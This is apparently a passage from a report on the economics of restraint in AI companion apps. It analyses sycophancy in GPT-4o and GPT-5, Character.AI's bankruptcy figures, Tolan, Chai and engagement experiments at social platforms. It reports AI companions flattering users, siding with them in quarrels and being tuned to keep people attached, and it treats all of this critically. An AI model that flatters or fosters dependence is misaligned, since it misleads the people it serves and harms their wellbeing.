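The protests about GPT-4o had several causes. GPT-5 flattered people less, which is a form of restraint, but many users also found it cold, and its character was different from GPT-4o's. About a week after the launch, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer and said that its internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy. If those tests were right, the company had restored some of what people missed without going back to flattery.

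### Three losses that produce the same protest

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister has talked to the same companion for a year, and then the company updates it. She might be upset for any of three reasons, only one of which is the companion's restraint.

| What the company changed | What she notices | Would a new user notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Short, formal replies, with no sympathy about her sister | Yes |
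| The familiar character | Different jokes and a different manner from the companion she knew | No |
| Flattery | The same warm companion, which now asks how her sister might have felt | Perhaps, but not as a change |

De Freitas and colleagues argue that Replika's users reacted so strongly because they felt they had lost their original companion. Research on personal identity suggests that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by morality and personality than by memories or desires. A companion that used to welcome a user's advances and now refuses them may therefore seem like someone else. The researchers expected that adding a feature could cause the same kind of grief if it damaged the relationship, so a company can't assume that users will welcome an improvement.

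Restraint can make a companion seem like a different character. If it has taken a user's side in ten quarrels and then questions her account of the eleventh, she may feel that she has lost a friend. For existing users, then, restraint is hard to separate from the loss of a familiar character.

New users make a cleaner test because they have no familiar character to lose. A company could randomly give them one of four versions, each with a warm or plain tone and a tendency either to agree or to question one-sided accounts. If people left the warm, questioning version no faster than the warm, agreeing one, premise 2 would be wrong about this kind of restraint. If they left only the plain versions faster, the company would know that it had been losing people because its companion was cold.

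This also suggests how a company could restrain a companion and lose fewer users. The company could build in the restraint from the start, or introduce it gradually while keeping the character's voice and memory the same. It could also tell existing users what is changing and why, which Luka did not do soon enough to prevent weeks of speculation.

### When short tests point the wrong way

An experiment like this would have to run for a long time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks, and it includes cases in which short and long tests had opposite results. The paper came out of a workshop with 18 people, many of whom had worked on systems that rank users' feeds.

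Facebook, for example, randomly chose some users to see a feed with fewer of its usual quality filters. The removed filters that mattered most were against clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than people whose feeds still had the filters.

YouTube saw a similar pattern when it began showing fewer videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group that still had the old system. YouTube might well have abandoned the change if it had judged the results after three weeks.

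Notifications are the closest parallel to restraint, since a company that sends fewer gives up an easy way to bring people back. Analysts at Meta described an experiment in which some Facebook users received only a few notifications. At first, these users were more satisfied but used Facebook less. Over the year-long experiment, their use slowly recovered and eventually exceeded that of people who received the usual number. The analysts thought that people who were interrupted less came to open the app more often on their own.

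Instagram reduced its notifications more selectively. It had been using a model to predict which notifications people would click, but someone who clicked might have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram switched to predicting which notifications would change what people did, then sent substantially fewer and saw no decline in engagement. A companion company might likewise find that some of the messages it sends to win users back only annoy them.

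A small improvement in retention can outweigh a noticeable drop in how much each person uses a companion. Suppose 1,000 people start using a flattering companion and another 1,000 start using a restrained one. Those with the restrained companion send 10 percent fewer messages each, but 8 percent of them leave each month instead of 10 percent. In a two-week test, restraint would look like a clear failure. After five months, 659 people would still be using the restrained companion and 590 the flattering one, and the restrained group would be sending slightly more messages in total. Over the lifetime of the two groups, the restrained companion would get 12.5 percent more use.

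The result depends entirely on the assumption that restraint reduces churn. If 11 percent of the restrained companion's users left each month, the company would lose both messages and users, and a longer test would only make the loss clearer. No published experiment appears to have measured whether restraint raises or lowers churn.

### How much feeds can teach companion companies

Some research on feeds also supports premise 2. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking posts by predicted engagement keeps people coming back. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds ordered mostly by time. Over the next three months, these users spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram. Several platforms had run similar experiments for months or years, and usage among people without ranked feeds never rose to match that of people with them.

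Platforms therefore did better when they adjusted engagement metrics with measures of quality than when they ignored engagement. A companion company could similarly keep learning from users' ratings while giving less weight to flattery. A company that ignored what users like would probably lose many of them.

Even the more limited lesson may not apply to companions. Clickbait disappoints people within seconds because the article doesn't deliver what the headline promised, and after enough disappointments they may open the app less. But flattery may not disappoint them at all. The woman who hears that her sister is to blame may never find out that the advice was bad, and if the two stop speaking, she may need the companion more. The participants who called the flattering model objective had no obvious reason to leave it.

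Feeds can also replace what they remove. When YouTube stopped recommending a tabloid-style video, it could recommend a better one that the viewer might enjoy just as much. A companion can likewise replace flattery with something kinder and more honest, but it has no substitute when it suggests going to bed. Some forms of restraint are therefore likely to reduce use more than others. The results from feeds apply best to notifications, which work in much the same way in both kinds of product.

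The closest evidence from a companion app is Chai's experiment, where the reward model that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. But the reward models that increased retention more helped the app avoid replies that users rejected, whereas a companion that restrains itself sometimes has to send replies that users like less.

The changes at Facebook and YouTube shifted use by half a percent or less in the early weeks, and only a company with very many users can detect effects that small. A smaller company could run a year-long experiment on restraint and still not know whether it had increased or reduced use.

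The published cases may also be a biased selection. A company has much more reason to publicise an experiment in which treating users better was profitable than one in which it drove them away. Some of the Facebook evidence is less subject to this bias because it comes from internal documents that the company didn't choose to release.

An internal Meta document, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, compared two ways of letting people hide the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72 percent of people hid likes when they had to turn the setting on, but 35 percent kept them hidden when that was the default. A default can therefore reach many more people than an optional setting, and the other 65 percent could reject it without leaving. A companion company could make honest disagreement the default and let adults switch it off, so that users who hate it have an alternative to cancelling.

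### Tolan

The company behind Tolan, the app with the animated alien, advertises restraint and appears to be growing. Its chief executive, Quinten Farmer, says it watches carefully for signs of a mental health crisis. According to CzechCrunch's *Svěřují mu svá největší tajemství*, the companion asks users about their relationships, and in a crisis it advises them to call someone such as a relative. This avoids one of the problems with referrals, because the companion already has some information about who the user could call. The company also says it makes its characters less compliant, so that they object if a user is rude to them.

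*Tolan Raises $30M For The AI Companion It Wants You To Trust* (Konrad, 2026) reports that about 250,000 people use Tolan each month. About 70 percent of them are women, 40 percent are parents, and one in six is caring for an ageing parent. Subscriptions have cost between $10 and $200 a month. In October 2026, the company raised $30 million from Union Square Ventures, Khosla Ventures and Homebrew, which doubled its total funding. It didn't disclose its valuation, but the data company PitchBook estimates it at more than $268 million, up from about $120 million at the previous round.

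The company says its annual recurring revenue has more than doubled in a year and is now well into the tens of millions of dollars. In 2025, GeekWire reported that it had more than 100,000 paying users and revenue of more than $1 million a month. Doubling that revenue would give at least $24 million a year, which is consistent with the newer claim. But both revenue figures come from the company, so their consistency is only weak evidence that they are right.

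Tolan's claim about retention is the most relevant to premise 2 and the hardest to interpret. The company reports that its "net user retention" after 30 days improved 115 percent over the past year. If 20 percent of new users stayed for 30 days a year ago, 43 percent would stay now. If only 5 percent stayed then, the figure would now be less than 11 percent, which would still be low. Tolan had more than 3 million downloads by 2025, so it now has at most about one monthly user for every twelve downloads. Most people who try the app evidently don't stay, though the same is probably true of its competitors.

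Those who stay use it a lot. Tolan's *Your friendly guide through life* claims more than 70 million conversations in the past year. If the app had 250,000 users throughout, that would be about 23 conversations a month each. One woman told Konrad that she talks to her Tolan nearly every day, often for an hour, and that it has helped her reorganise her apartment and resist buying things she can't afford. Discouraging those purchases shows some restraint, but it doesn't cost Tolan's own company money.

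The company has also surveyed its users. Tolan says 86 percent had got through an emotionally difficult experience with its help, and 73 percent had managed or improved a relationship. In an earlier survey of 602 users, those who used the app several times a week reported emotional gains. But people who were disappointed had probably left already, and with no comparison group the company can't know how many would have managed just as well without the app.

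Even if these figures are correct, they don't show that restraint caused the growth. Over the same period, Tolan became more of an assistant. It now works mainly by voice, keeps track of topics, reads grocery labels over video and suggests meals, and people may be staying for these features. Its typical user is between 30 and 45 and often has a family, so she may want less flattery than a lonely teenager does and be better able to pay. CzechCrunch also points out that no one has independently checked how Tolan's characters behave in practice. They might flatter people as much as other companions do.

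If Tolan's characters have behaved this way since its users joined, those users also never saw their companion become more restrained. People who wanted a more compliant companion could choose another app. Tolan could therefore grow even if premise 2 were true of most people, as long as enough of the rest found the app. Such growth would still matter to a company deciding whether it can afford restraint, because the company needs only enough customers to cover its costs, not most of the people who want an AI companion.

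According to Konrad, limits on use and new price tiers have sometimes set off waves of complaints on Tolan's Reddit and Discord forums too. The company still reports that more people are staying, which is another reason not to treat forum complaints as a measure of how many users leave.

Tolan plans to offer its first free version. This will be a harder test of whether people stay with a companion that restrains itself, because it will bring in users who haven't already decided it is worth at least $10 a month.

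## Does more use mean more profit?

Tolan's free version will cost money to run whether or not its users ever pay. This counts against premise 3, that lost use is lost profit. Because inference cost grows with every message, an extra hour of chat can cost the company more than that hour brings in.

### The profit from one more hour

The profit from one more hour of use is:

Profit = added revenue − inference cost

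An hour of chat on Character.AI costs the company roughly 2 to 5 cents in computing, assuming it takes 100 to 200 queries. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7.0 million a month, according to Business Today, which credits Reuters. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* reports that the service handles more than a billion queries a day. At 30 billion queries a month, each one costs about 0.023 cents.

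This is an average, and the cost of a given hour can differ. A company that has already rented its processors can serve a few more people at a quiet time for almost nothing, while at the busiest time it may have to rent more. Some of the $7.0 million probably paid for work other than chat.

The added revenue depends on how the company charges. The table uses a cost of 4 cents an hour and invented but plausible prices, and subtracts a 30 percent app store fee from any purchase.

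| How the company charges | Assumption | Added revenue | Profit from the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | The monthly fee stays the same | 0 cents | −4 cents |
| Advertising | Twelve advertisements at half a cent each | 6 cents | +2 cents |
| In-app purchases | One hour in twenty leads to a $1.99 purchase | 7 cents | +3 cents |
| Usage limit, before the user reaches it | No advertisements | 0 cents | −4 cents |
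| Usage limit, after the user reaches it | The user pays 50 cents for another hour | 35 cents | +31 cents |

With a flat subscription, every extra hour of use reduces the company's profit, but only very heavy use leads to a loss. A $9.99 subscription leaves $6.99 after the store's fee, which covers 175 hours a month, or almost six hours a day. Someone who chats for four hours a day costs the company $4.80 a month and leaves it $2.19, while someone who chats for ten minutes a day costs it 20 cents and leaves it $6.79.

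At half a cent per advertisement, the company must show eight an hour to cover its costs. Above that rate, every extra hour of use adds profit. The company could also show more advertisements per hour, but then people may leave.

With in-app purchases, a company earns more from particular moments than from long conversations. In the example, it loses money on nineteen hours out of twenty, so it does best if it can create the situations in which people pay, such as the quarrels that led one of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees to buy more messages.

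A usage limit that a company lifts for a fee isn't there for the user's sake, even if it looks like restraint. The company benefits when users reach the limit quickly and want to continue badly enough to pay. If they stop instead, the company saves the cost of serving them for longer.

All these results depend on the price of computing. Sacra reports that a change in January 2026 halved Character.AI's cost per token, the small unit of text companies use to measure a model's output. If an hour of use cost 2 cents instead of 4, revenue from four advertisements would cover it. A company that is willing to let people leave today because they are expensive to serve may want them to stay once replies become cheaper.

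### Why a flat subscription still rewards attachment

Keeping a subscriber is worth far more to the company than the few cents that an hour of chat costs. If a subscriber chats for an hour a day, or 30 hours a month, the company keeps $5.79 a month after paying the store's fee and $1.20 for computing. If 10 percent of subscribers leave each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months, and the company keeps $57.90 in total.

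Now suppose the company makes its character clingier, and the average subscriber chats for 40 hours a month. Computing costs rise by 40 cents a month per subscriber. If churn stays at 10 percent, the company loses $4.00 per subscriber. But if people also find the character harder to give up and churn falls to 8 percent, each subscriber brings in about $67.40. The change pays for itself if it lowers churn below about 9.3 percent.

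Restraint can raise profit in the same way. If the company lets conversations end sooner and the average subscriber chats for only 20 hours a month, it saves 40 cents per subscriber each month. Its profit rises unless churn goes above about 10.7 percent. Answering "good night" with "good night" could easily keep churn below that level. Encouraging a lonely subscriber to rebuild her friendships might not, because she may stop needing the companion.

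Use can also turn free users into subscribers. If ten extra hours of use make a free user one percentage point more likely to subscribe, those hours are worth about 58 cents to the company and cost it 40 cents.

Premise 3 is therefore wrong about hours but largely right about customers. Under a flat fee, the most profitable subscriber can't bear to lose the character but seldom talks to it. A company that charges this way has little reason to keep people talking late into the night, but it still has a reason to make them attached, which a critic who looks only at time spent would miss.

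### What Character.AI earned and spent

Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 made public the kind of figures that companion companies usually keep private. Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа* (2026), which draws on the news site 404 Media's reading of the court documents, reports August revenue of $5.3 million, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. The company had about 12 million monthly users. It spent $19.7 million on pay and benefits from January to August, according to Spider's Web's *Serwery pożarły ich żywcem. Upadek, który obnaża brutalną prawdę o biznesie AI* (2026).

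The table sets August's revenue against the average monthly costs for January to August.

| | Per month | Per monthly user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $2.8 million | 23 cents |
| Advertising | $2.5 million | 21 cents |
| **Total revenue** | **$5.3 million** | **44 cents** |
| Computing | $7.0 million | 58 cents |
| Pay and benefits | $2.5 million | 21 cents |
| **Loss after these costs** | **$4.2 million** | **35 cents** |

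The company lost about 14 cents a month on the average user, even before paying its employees. Twice as many users of the same kind would have doubled the monthly gap between revenue and computing costs from $1.7 million to $3.4 million.

Mint reports that the company told the court it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Computing and pay account for only $4.2 million of this, leaving $3.8 million to $4.8 million, or about half, unexplained. *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* (Archer, 2026) reports that the company blamed high legal costs as well as high operating costs, so legal fees must be part of the gap. Marketing, moderation and age checks also cost money, and if the subscription figure is before app store fees, those fees could add as much as $840,000. August was the best month for revenue, and computing that month may have cost more or less than average.

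These figures directly test premise 3 for people who didn't pay. Advertising brought in 36 cents for every dollar spent on computing. Subscribers used some of that computing, but at $9.99 each there were only about 280,000 of them, or 2 percent of users. Even if they did a third of all the chatting, serving the other two-thirds would have cost $4.7 million a month, nearly twice what advertising earned. The average hour of free chat therefore lost money, and the company would have been better off without it unless it was going to lead to a subscription.

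Finance.ua also reports that users spend an average of two hours a day chatting. If that were true of all 12 million users, an hour of chat would cost only about 1 cent, but the average probably includes only people who open the app on a given day. Either way, advertising revenue covered the same small share of the bill.

### The ban on open-ended chat for minors

In 2025, before it restricted teenagers' use, Character.AI had 20 million monthly users and annualised revenue of about $30 million, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. That is $2.5 million a month, or 12.5 cents per user. Spider's Web puts that year's computing costs at $10 million a month, or 50 cents per user. The company was losing even more on each user than it would in 2026.

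In October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit. They could still use other features, such as tools for making videos and stories. MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies* reports that the company told its teenage users it didn't take the step lightly, "but we do think that it's the right thing to do". The company also planned to check users' ages with its own models and an outside service.

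The company removed its product's main feature for some users and told them this was the right thing to do, which looks like very strong restraint. But it was also facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission and a proposed federal ban, so its motives can't have been purely protective.

The ban may have saved money. According to Finance.ua, the people whose data were at stake in the bankruptcy included at least 2 million children. If 2 million minors had each cost the company and brought in the 2025 average per user, ending their use would have reduced its losses by about $750,000 a month. But teenagers probably aren't average. They may chat more than adults and pay less, which would make the saving larger. Some would also have become paying adults, which would make it smaller.

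By the time of the bankruptcy, monthly users had fallen from 20 million to about 12 million. It isn't clear how much of that fall came after the ban, because the company's figure of more than 20 million was still being cited in May 2026 and may have been out of date. But revenue rose from $2.8 million in December 2025 to $5.3 million in August 2026, according to *Les documents relatifs à la faillite de Character.ai*. Revenue per user rose from 12.5 cents to 44 cents, about three and a half times as much.

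The figure of $2.8 million appears both as December's total revenue and as August's subscription revenue, so someone may have confused the two. But both figures could well be right, because the December total is close to the $2.5 million a month from earlier in 2025, and August's subscription and advertising revenue add up to that month's reported total.

### Advertisements, limits and complaints

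Character.AI found several ways to earn more from fewer people. It introduced advertising in mid-2025 and paid extra features in early 2026, and it tightened limits on free use. It also cut costs. Spider's Web reports that the company stopped developing its own base models, adapted openly available ones instead, and reduced its staff. Monthly spending on computing fell from $13.8 million in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and $7.0 million in 2026.

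404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes hundreds of angry posts about these changes on the Character.AI forum on Reddit, and several separate forums for people who were resisting them or looking for alternatives. Users complained about advertisements, usage limits, content filters, age checks and the removal of models they liked. One user called the replacement model, PipSqueak 2, "lobotomized" and generic. A thread in which employees asked for feedback on it drew 1,000 comments, almost all negative.

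One popular post was titled "I'm no longer addicted, I guess". If the user meant it, the product getting worse had helped them stop using it compulsively, which is what a break reminder is supposed to do. The company was trying to save money, so this wouldn't count as restraint.

The complaints came in the same year that revenue nearly doubled. Advertisements and limits can annoy most users and still raise income, at least for a while, if enough people put up with them or pay. The longer-term effect on churn might have been worse, but the company did not survive long enough for anyone to measure it.

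### Bankruptcy and auction

Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It still had about $57 million in cash and investments, according to *Les documents relatifs à la faillite de Character.ai*, enough to cover six or seven months of losses. The company had looked for new funding, but only one of 28 potential partners made an offer, which Finance.ua reports was unworkable.

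By then most of the staff were leaving for Disney, which had hired the previous chief executive as its chief technology officer. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that 66 of the company's 86 employees went. Disney expected to pay them $180 million over three years. It offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology, which suggests that it valued the engineers far more than their software.

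*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the app, brand and models in the December auction, with a bid worth more than $32 million. The bidder is a new company backed by a venture fund, and $24.7 million of its bid was in cash, according to CNA. Disney won the licence with its original bid of $20 million. Smirks and Pangs said it would keep the service running, but the sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. Both sales needed a judge's approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expected to complete them around the end of the month.

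At August's rate, $32 million is about six months of revenue, while Chai's claimed valuation is about thirty times its annual revenue. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the $32 million is the price of a bankrupt company's assets and Chai's valuation is its own published estimate. But a large and devoted audience clearly wasn't enough to make Character.AI valuable.

The new owner may have a better chance of making a profit. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company sought to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows. If revenue holds at $5.3 million, the buyer would need to cut computing costs by about a quarter to break even on serving users, before covering pay and all other expenses.

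### Why this can't settle whether restraint pays

Character.AI's revenue nearly doubled after it banned teenagers from its main feature, but the company was bankrupt within a year of the ban. Neither outcome shows whether restraint is commercially fatal.

Some of the company's problems predate the ban, so the ban can't have caused them. The company was already losing a great deal of money. BetaKit's *Is Character.ai the first AI domino?* puts the company's operating expenses at $18.5 million a month in 2025. With revenue of $2.8 million in December, that implies a monthly loss of more than $15 million, well above the $8 million to $9 million a month it was losing by August 2026. Its founders had also left for Google more than a year before the ban.

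The rise in revenue doesn't show that the ban helped, either. Advertising, paid features and tighter limits all arrived or expanded over the same period, and any of them could have raised revenue. We also can't tell from the accounts what would have happened without the ban. The company might have kept more users but faced even higher legal costs.

The ban is also a poor test of the restraint that matters for premise 3, because it excluded a whole age group. A restrained companion keeps its users but sometimes gives them a less pleasing reply. Nothing in the accounts indicates that Character.AI's characters became more honest with adults or better at letting them leave.

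Monthly records that separated adults from minors could answer more of the question. An analyst could check whether adults' spending or churn changed in November 2025, and again when advertisements and limits were introduced. But the records still wouldn't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of bad publicity.

### Chai's growth

Chai is the obvious example of engagement making money. It trained its models to lengthen conversations and retain users. Chai Research's *CHAI AI Dominates Social AI Vertical with 3X Growth* (2026) puts the company's annual recurring revenue at $20 million at the start of 2025 and $58 million at the end. Sacra gives about $40 million, and the company claims more than $80 million in a later press release.

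These figures could be consistent if they describe Chai at different times. Annual recurring revenue is normally the latest month's subscription income multiplied by twelve, so it changes quickly in a growing business. Sacra's undated $40 million would fit the middle of 2025. It would also be close to Chai's total revenue for that year, which would be about $39 million if the yearly rate grew steadily from $20 million to $58 million. Reaching the claimed $80 million would then require further growth of about 38 percent in 2026. None of these figures are audited, and most come from Chai.

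If the figures are right, Chai was earning about $4.8 million a month by the end of 2025, when Character.AI was earning $2.8 million. Sacra reports that Chai had more than 10 million users when its annual revenue was about $40 million. If those were monthly users, each brought in about 33 cents a month, less than Character.AI earned per user in August 2026. Chai could make a profit on 33 cents only if it spent much less to serve each user than Character.AI did. Sacra attributes part of Chai's success to its use of its own small models, which cost less to run.

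Chai's revenue growth doesn't show whether it makes a profit, however, because the company doesn't publish its costs. It spent a significant part of its capital in 2025 on attracting new users, and it expects to recover that spending within a year. Suppose it pays $10 to attract a user who brings in $1 a month after computing costs. It recovers the $10 after ten months, but loses $7 if the user leaves after three. A company that grows this way depends heavily on keeping users, which gives it a strong reason to make them attached.

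Chai's case therefore supports a modest version of premise 3, that a company can build a growing business on engagement if each hour of use is cheap enough to serve. But Chai may not have earned less with a more restrained companion, because its own experiment found that the model that lengthened chats most wasn't the best at keeping users for a month. According to Sacra, Replika is much smaller than Character.AI but earns more from each user because it relies more on subscriptions.

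### Woebot's closure

People who doubt that restraint can survive sometimes point to Woebot, a chatbot that the psychologist Alison Darcy launched in 2017 to teach techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. It mostly used replies its staff had written in advance, and it was designed to help people change unhelpful thoughts rather than to keep them company. About 1.5 million people had used it before its maker closed it on 30 June 2025.

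In comments to the health news site STAT, Darcy attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, rather than to lack of demand. She also said that the agency had no clear route for approving products that use large language models, even though users increasingly expected this technology.

Founders have reasons to blame regulators, and a more popular app might have found the money to continue. But unlike Replika or Chai, Woebot in its later years sought customers mainly among employers and health systems rather than individuals, so its closure is weak evidence about whether a lonely adult would pay for an honest companion. The closure does suggest a perverse incentive, because a company that claims to treat depression has to prove it to a regulator. It may be able to avoid that expense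 by offering an always-available friend instead and making no medical claim.

### Google's experiments with fewer advertisements

A company can also gain by giving up short-term income. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), a paper by Google researchers, examines whether people who see bad advertisements in Google's search results learn to ignore good ones too, an effect the paper calls ads blindness.

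An ordinary A/B test can't show whether past advertisements have changed people's willingness to click, because the two groups are still seeing different advertisements and may simply be responding to what is on the screen. The researchers therefore showed random groups different advertisements for a period, then showed everyone the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned. They found that people became more willing to click after seeing relevant advertisements that led to good pages, and less willing after seeing poor ones.

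Google used these findings when it halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search results. The researchers conclude that showing fewer advertisements can be neutral or even positive for a business in the long run. Suppose, for example, that a company removes the worst half of its advertisements, which bring in 10 percent of its revenue. It recovers the loss if people become about 11 percent more likely to click on the rest.

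Character.AI, a companion app that shows advertisements, might have earned more over several years by showing fewer and better ones, and its users might have complained less. But it had only months of cash left, so it couldn't wait for people to change their habits, as Google could. A restrained policy that loses money for a year before it pays may be a good investment, but a struggling company can't afford it.

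The study is weaker evidence about whether restraint in conversation increases profit. It measured how people respond to advertisements, and someone who clicks on a good advertisement has usually found something they were looking for. It doesn't show that a companion earns more when it tells people what they don't want to hear.

### What advertising in ChatGPT changes

Companies that offer general assistants used to have little direct reason to keep free users talking, because each hour of use only added to their costs. In 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements to people on ChatGPT's free and cheaper plans, so time spent on those plans can now bring in revenue.

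The amounts are still small. If ChatGPT's advertising brings in $1 billion a year, as Sacra estimates, and its app has a billion monthly users, that is about 8 cents per user per month, compared with 21 cents for Character.AI. The $1 billion is about an eighth of what OpenAI spent on inference in 2025. The average free conversation almost certainly still loses money, but more advertisements or cheaper replies could change that.

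Some conversations are worth more to advertisers than others. Someone asking which running shoes to buy is worth much more than someone saying at midnight that nobody else understands them, unless the company is willing to exploit that feeling. When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it said that ads wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health. If it keeps to this, a long conversation about loneliness will earn nothing directly, but it could help form a habit, and the same person may come back the next day to ask about shoes.

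When free users' time brought in no money, OpenAI gave up less revenue by keeping its promise to judge ChatGPT less by time spent. Outside researchers could test whether OpenAI is keeping this promise by sending the same conversations to plans with and without advertisements, using the same model, and comparing the responses when the user says goodbye. If the version with advertisements asked more questions and let users go less readily, OpenAI would need to explain the difference.

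## Can one company show restraint alone? Competition, liability and law

People who leave a companion product don't always go to a rival, though premise 4 is that rivals take the users who leave a restrained one. The woman who deleted Character.AI after her breakup went back to her friends. Others leave for reasons unrelated to restraint, such as a lower price or a better image generator elsewhere.

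Both competition and the law affect whether restraint is profitable. Lawsuits can make it expensive to harm users, and a law can require the same restraint from every company.

### Two companies in an invented market

Imagine two companies, Alder and Birch, with a million subscribers between them (all numbers here are invented). If both show restraint or neither does, each has 500,000. If only one does, 200,000 of its subscribers move to the other. A restrained companion earns $60 a year per subscriber after costs. An unrestrained one earns $50, because people chat for longer and every hour costs money to serve.

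The table shows each company's annual profit.

| | Birch is restrained | Birch is unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is restrained** | Alder $30 million, Birch $30 million | Alder $18 million, Birch $35 million |
| **Alder is unrestrained** | Alder $35 million, Birch $18 million | Alder $25 million, Birch $25 million |

If Birch shows restraint, Alder can raise its profit from $30 million to $35 million by abandoning restraint. If Birch has abandoned restraint, Alder can raise its profit from $18 million to $25 million by doing the same. Birch faces the same choice, so each company gains by abandoning restraint whatever the other does. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both companies end up with $25 million, although each would earn $30 million if both kept their restraint.

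With these profits per subscriber, the dilemma exists only if more than 100,000 people, or one in five of the restrained company's subscribers, would switch. If fewer than about 83,000 would switch, restraint is more profitable whatever the rival does. Between those two figures, each company does best by copying the other, so restraint can last if each expects the other to maintain it.

The outcome also depends on whether restraint would lead some people to give up companions altogether. Suppose 150,000 of each company's subscribers would rather have no companion than a restrained one. If both companies were restrained, each would keep 350,000 subscribers and earn $21 million, less than the $25 million it earns without restraint. The companies would then avoid restraint because it is less profitable for both of them, not because of competition, and they would oppose a law that required it.

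### Adding a cost for each harmed user

Now suppose that an unrestrained companion seriously harms one more subscriber in every 1,000 each year than a restrained one would. If each harmed subscriber costs the company an average of $10,000 in legal fees, settlements and fines, its profit per subscriber falls by $10 a year.

| Average cost per harmed user | Profit from abandoning restraint alone | Profit if both abandon it | Each company's best choice |
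|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $35 million | $25 million | Abandon restraint |
| $10,000 | $28 million | $20 million | Copy the rival |
| $20,000 | $21 million | $15 million | Keep restraint |

A company still earns $30 million if both companies show restraint and $18 million if only it does. The dilemma disappears once the average cost passes about $7,100, and above $14,000 restraint is the more profitable choice even if the rival shows none.

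These averages include harmed people who never sue. If only one harmed person in 100 receives any money, each successful case must cost the company $1.4 million to reach an average of $14,000. The required amount also rises as harm becomes rarer. If an unrestrained companion harmed one subscriber in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, each successful case would have to cost $14 million to have the same effect.

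### Does the real market work this way?

Nobody has published the most important figure, the number of people who leave a companion for a rival because of its restraint. Almost half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred a chatbot that didn't simply agree with them, so some people might move towards a restrained companion. If 200,000 of Alder's subscribers moved to Birch, but 100,000 of Birch's were tired of flattery and moved to Alder, Birch would no longer gain by being the first to abandon restraint.

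Attachment also makes switching harder. A participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study tried and failed to recreate his companion elsewhere after OpenAI changed it. Someone who has talked to the same character for two years loses it by moving to a rival, which isn't a concern for someone choosing a first companion. Premise 4 is therefore more likely to be true of new users than of long-standing ones.

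The invented game also has only one round, while real companies can respond to each other. If Birch copied Alder after three months, Alder would have gained about $1.25 million, but would then earn $5 million a year less than if both had kept restraint. After another three months, its losses would outweigh its gain. The threat of being copied could therefore keep both companies restrained, but only if each could tell what the other was doing. That is hard when hundreds of companies sell companions and any of them can make its model more flattering without announcing it. Regular published tests of how models handle quarrels and goodbyes would make it harder for a company to abandon restraint unnoticed.

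### Growth pressure inside OpenAI

In October 2025, soon after OpenAI had made ChatGPT less flattering, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he also wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5 percent by the end of the year.

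Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*. But Google launched a popular image generator in August, so the increase isn't good evidence that people left ChatGPT because it flattered them less.

On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". Bloomberg confirmed through its own sources that he sent a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT (*OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). The memo also delayed work on advertising, which suggests that the company then cared more about keeping users than about earning more from them.

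According to a *Wall Street Journal* report reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He wanted it to top rankings such as LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers side by side. He also wanted more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations and can lead it to mirror a user's tone.

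User signals had already contributed to GPT-4o's success and its sycophancy. ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these choices hardly improved on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena. One person who worked on the model called the increase in daily users a "wow" bump. Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

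OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company builds ChatGPT to help people thrive and reach their goals. The company told the *Journal* that balancing user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing lets it make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable. It had also changed its training to limit the influence of user feedback, and in October it reported a 65 percent drop in replies that fell short of its mental health guidelines.

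OpenAI's statements and the memo could both be accurate. A model can learn from users' choices to give clearer answers as well as more flattering ones, and people may have disliked GPT-5 for being cold rather than for being honest. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, less than three months after the memo, even though some users were devoted to it. That is hard to explain if the company would do anything to keep users.

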